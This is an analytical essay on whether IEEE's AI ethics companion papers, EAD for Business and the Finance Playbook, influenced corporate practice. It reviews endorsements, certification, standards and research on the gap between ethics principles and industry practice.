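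An update matters more for the playbook than for the other papers, because the group based the playbook's levels on what leading firms were doing in 2020 and expected the roadmap to change with the technology. A bank that relies on Version 1.0 today will find no entry for generative AI among the playbook's twenty uses.

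## Did the papers change what companies do?

The companion papers probably didn't change much about what companies do. No company appears to have published an account of changing an AI product or procedure because of one of them. GFT, a technology consultancy, came closest, with a sentence that described building the Finance Playbook into its methods. The IEEE's standards and certification programme have had more visible effects, but both were under way before the first companion paper came out.

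Companies rarely publish their internal procedures, so some may have used the papers without outsiders knowing. For example, a product manager could have copied the record-keeping list from EAD for Business into a team template.

### The people who took part

Staff of large companies, including IBM, Google, LEGO and BP, sat on the EAD for Business committee, though only as individuals. Their membership is weak evidence that the paper influenced companies, because it concerns what went into the paper. The IEEE printed statements by ten of the members, and some statements describe policies their employers already had. Annie Jean-Baptiste of Google mentioned the company's AI principles and its work on product inclusion. Anna Bethke of Intel listed a code of conduct and human rights principles, though she saw a need to expand Intel's principles as it used more AI.

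In February 2022, Havens was still promoting the paper by naming IBM, Google, Salesforce and Intel as employers of committee members. An audience could easily have taken this for corporate backing.

Schiff, Rakova and Ayesh (2021) argue in *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* that a company is best understood as a set of cooperating and competing groups of individuals. An IEEE committee member could therefore return to work with better arguments and strengthen one of those groups, even if the company never endorsed the committee's paper. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

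### IBM's guide borrowed from the main report

IBM's short guide to AI ethics is the usual example of uptake. Desmond cited it in 2020 as a sign that companies were taking up the First Edition, and the IEEE has printed a passage from the guide under the heading "Praise for Ethically Aligned Design".

The later edition of IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) names the IEEE's Global Initiative as one of four groups whose attention to AI ethics businesses should copy, along with the World Economic Forum, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Partnership on AI. It also refers readers to *Ethically Aligned Design* for related resources, but the footnote leads to Version 2, the draft that the First Edition had replaced three years earlier. IBM mentions none of the companion papers.

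With EAD for Business, IBM seems to have influenced the IEEE rather than the reverse. Adam Cutler and Milena Pribic, who chaired the IEEE committee, are the two designers named as contacts in IBM's guide. The committee quoted an earlier edition of the guide at length. The two documents also share, almost word for word, a sentence saying that ethical decision-making is more than another kind of technical problem solving.

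IBM's guide is practical, but it does not document a change at IBM either. Its running example is a team designing a voice assistant for hotel rooms. Guests can switch the assistant off, and while it waits for its wake word, it deletes the audio it picks up every five seconds. These are good design choices, but the example appears to be invented.

### Banks and consultants endorsed the playbook

The Finance Playbook has the best endorsements of any companion paper. It opens with 26 statements of support, some from staff at HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Bank of Canada and Scotiabank. Amy Shi-Nash of HSBC called it a "much needed practical roadmap". Many of these statements credit the companion paper by name, which IBM's guide does not do.

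They also come from the project's steering committee and main contributors, and five are from IBM staff. The IEEE printed them in the playbook, so they were written before anyone had used the finished version.

Simon Thompson, GFT's head of data science in the UK, made the strongest claim of adoption, writing that the consultancy was "incorporating the playbook into our advisory and delivery methodologies". If it did, the playbook may have reached several banks. But Thompson named no client or project and did not say what GFT would do differently, and GFT seems to have published no later account.

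IBM Canada also credited the playbook by name, a month after its release. In IBM's *AI & Ethics* (2021), Pavel Abdur-Rahman, who had chaired the project, suggested that readers use it as an internal resource or as a "door-opener" to discussions with top executives. He invited them to contact IBM's experts for a briefing or workshop, and wrote that IBM Canada was establishing relationships with "experts and targeted buyers". The playbook was evidently useful for selling consultancy, which is a change in what the company did but not in how it built AI.

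Three years later, the playbook was still not an obvious reference for banks. BizTech's *How Can Banks Implement AI Ethically?* (2024) directed them to guidelines from the Global Initiative and to a White House executive order, but did not mention the playbook. It also reported a study by the research firm Evident in which only 16 of 50 banks had alluded to having responsible AI principles in the previous few years. Most of those banks did not help write the playbook, so the figure is weak evidence about the ones that did.

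### Standards and certification started earlier

The IEEE's formal standards are a more promising place to look for influence, because companies can claim to meet them, but the companion papers did not start them. Koene (2018) already described a series of standards projects numbered up to P7010, where the P marks an unfinished standard. *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, a British research institute, traces the bias standard to the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

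| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | The IEEE releases the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* and begins the bias project in conjunction with it |
| 2018 | Work begins on the certification criteria |
| March 2019 | The First Edition lists the approved standards projects |
| April 2020 | EAD for Business comes out |
| April 2021 | The Finance Playbook comes out |
| January 2025 | The IEEE publishes the bias standard, IEEE 7003, after seven years of work |

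The companion papers could still have affected the text of IEEE 7003, since the working group was drafting the standard when they appeared. But Horizon credits the Global Initiative and mentions none of the papers.

The IEEE Standards Association's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* lists published standards on ethical concerns in system design (IEEE 7000), transparency (7001) and employers' handling of staff data (7005). The association offers free access to its standards on AI ethics and governance, which removes one barrier for small firms. It does not say how many companies use them.

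CertifAIEd, the certification programme, has named users. The IEEE describes a process with four phases. The company and the assessors first agree on the scope, then work out the system's ethical risks and which criteria apply. The assessment comes next, followed by the award of the mark. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

According to the IEEE, Vienna was the first city to earn its CertifAIEd mark. Peter Weinelt, the city's deputy director general, told the IEEE that Vienna had its programme certified because it wanted to prioritise data protection from the beginning. In October 2024, the German testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) announced its first CertifAIEd certificate, for the Austrian logistics startup Digicust.

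Plenty of people are available to carry out assessments. Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* put the number of authorised assessors at 167, in 28 countries, but this is a poor measure of demand because many people train as assessors for their careers. Silicon Canals also reported that MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, had used a related IEEE specification in developing its own quality and testing standards. In 2026 the IEEE was offering lead assessors a licence to examine products for a separate registry, with an annual fee for each company whose product they assessed.

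If the Finance Playbook succeeded in promoting the IEEE's certification, some financial firms should hold it. The best-publicised holders are a city government and a logistics startup. If a bank listed in the IEEE's public registry of certified products credited the playbook, that would be good evidence of influence.

The certification criteria aren't evidence of the companion papers' influence either. IEEE Computer Society's *AI Is Everywhere* dates the criteria's development to 2018–2021, which overlaps with the first two papers. It attributes the criteria's 2023–2024 review to the rapid growth of AI and discusses new regulation in Europe and the United States.

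### Do ethics guidelines change what developers do?

Research on other guidelines gives some idea of what to expect. In 2018 McNamara and colleagues tested whether reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, changed software developers' decisions. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports that McNamara's team concluded the code had no impact on practitioners' work. This result may not fully apply to EAD for Business and the playbook, which suggest procedures, whereas a code mostly states duties, but it is evidence against the idea that giving people a document is enough.

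Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five AI companies, using themes drawn partly from *Ethically Aligned Design*. The companies ranged from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six interviewees said that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not take ethics into account.

The interviews suggest why. One chief technology officer tried to use the word "ethics" as little as possible because colleagues understood it in different ways and could decide it had nothing to do with them. Practical questions received more attention. All five companies wanted developers to be able to see how their systems worked, though only three had taken clear steps to ensure it. At a company making medical AI, regulation had settled many of the questions, and the respondent admitted that the team thought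 less about ethics as a result.

Six people are too few to support conclusions about the industry, but the study is useful as a baseline because it came out before any companion paper. The researchers observed that the Global Initiative had not yet given practitioners specific tools or methods, which is roughly the gap that EAD for Business and the playbook were meant to fill. Studying the same companies again after 2021 would have shown whether they filled it.

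Schiff and colleagues offer six explanations for the gap between principles and practice:

- companies' incentives conflict with responsible use
- AI affects people in more ways than developers usually consider
- engineers, social scientists and others frame problems differently
- responsibility is spread over too many people
- companies manage their knowledge of ethical risks badly
- there are too many competing tools and frameworks

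EAD for Business offers advice on several of these problems, including rewarding ethical decisions, building mixed teams and keeping better records. But as one more set of guidelines, it makes the last problem slightly worse. The researchers cited IBM's *Everyday Ethics* as one of the more concrete company documents and said that Salesforce's emphasised abstract principles. A Salesforce employee had sat on the IEEE committee, so taking part did not guarantee that an employer would make concrete commitments. The researchers' article analyses the problem but does not measure how much each cause matters.

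*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source of evidence, a review of 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, so they cover the years before and after the first companion papers.

Practice improved over that period. In the early studies, staff often tested for unfairness only after a public incident, or because one colleague cared about it. After 2023, more companies had regular procedures and specialised roles. Some had made good documentation a KPI for staff.

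This looks a lot like the advice in EAD for Business, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence because much of that advice was already in circulation. For example, the IEEE committee did not invent model cards or datasheets, and companies could learn about them from many other sources.

The old problems also persisted:

- More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners lacked expertise or training.
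- More than 120 mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.
- More than 100 found that guidelines and tools were too abstract for real projects.

One of the surveys covered more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations were struggling to apply guidelines from the big technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not match particular stages of development. The playbook's list of uses was a reasonable attempt to avoid this problem for banks, but EAD for Business is more likely to have the same problem.

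Deng and colleagues can show that practice changed, but they can seldom show why. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, and 106 relied on interviews. Most of the studies also predate the widespread use of generative AI or do not focus on it.

In a 2023 study, practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a practical guide for product teams, had helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. Nobody seems to have recorded practitioners saying anything similar about an IEEE companion paper.

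### Could the effect be slow?

A defender of the papers could reply that documents often influence companies indirectly. A student might learn an idea in a course, use its vocabulary at work and help to write a standard ten years later. By then the student may not remember where the idea came from, and a search for companies that credit the IEEE would miss the influence.

Havens told Desmond that the principles in *Ethically Aligned Design* would probably enter university courses because many of its contributors were academics. Some did. In the IEEE (2023) paper for educators, committee members wrote that they "infuse these principles within our coursework". The IEEE also licenses a curriculum based on CertifAIEd to other institutions.

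Attitudes in companies have shifted too. One researcher in the review by Deng and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners reported that the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Other studies found that people learn much of this work from mentors and colleagues, which leaves few citations.

It is a reasonable guess that the companion papers slowly influenced attitudes, but most of the credit would go to the First Edition. The educators' paper describes teaching that its authors were already doing with the First Edition, so the paper did not cause that teaching. Attitudes also had other reasons to change in those years, including privacy law, public scandals and the arrival of generative AI. No one has yet run a fair test, which would follow students into their jobs and compare those who had used the companion papers with similar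 students who had not.

### What companies turn to now

Companies that want guidance today have better-known options, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which practitioners were adapting frameworks of this kind, including NIST's, to their own organisations. NIST's framework is voluntary too, so the fact that the IEEE papers are not binding cannot fully explain why they attracted less notice. A government agency's name probably helps a framework get noticed, especially when companies expect regulation to follow.

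Another option is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Auditors can certify a company against it, and companies like to announce their certification. In *An Industry First in Ethical AI Governance*, the digital advertising firm IAS says it was among the first in the world to obtain the certificate, and that it also holds a responsible AI certificate from TrustArc. These are the firm's own claims, but a customer can ask to see a certificate.

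The European Union's AI Act is legally binding. The draft was already a selling point for the playbook in May 2021, when IBM warned banks that it would affect lending and could bring fines of up to 6% of global sales. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

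The delay may matter less because companies often prepare for rules before they take effect. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation leads companies to write policies, create roles and set aside money, and that staff use this prospect to win support from managers. They also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its products. The IEEE now advertises CertifAIEd partly as preparation for the AI Act.

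The Global Initiative has also changed direction. In 2023, its executive committee agreed on a second phase, Global Initiative 2.0. The IEEE says this phase will promote a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design", which means building safety into AI systems from the start instead of only managing risks later. The initiative also plans to explore standards for generative AI, develop toolkits for particular industries and government sectors, and form a community of "AI Safety Champions".

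The toolkits are the closest successors to the companion papers, and the IEEE intends to align them with its certification work. The programme also includes a campaign to "revitalise" the IEEE 7000 series, which suggests the standards are less widely known than the IEEE would like. The companion papers do not appear in the plan or among the resources on the IEEE Standards Association's main AI page.
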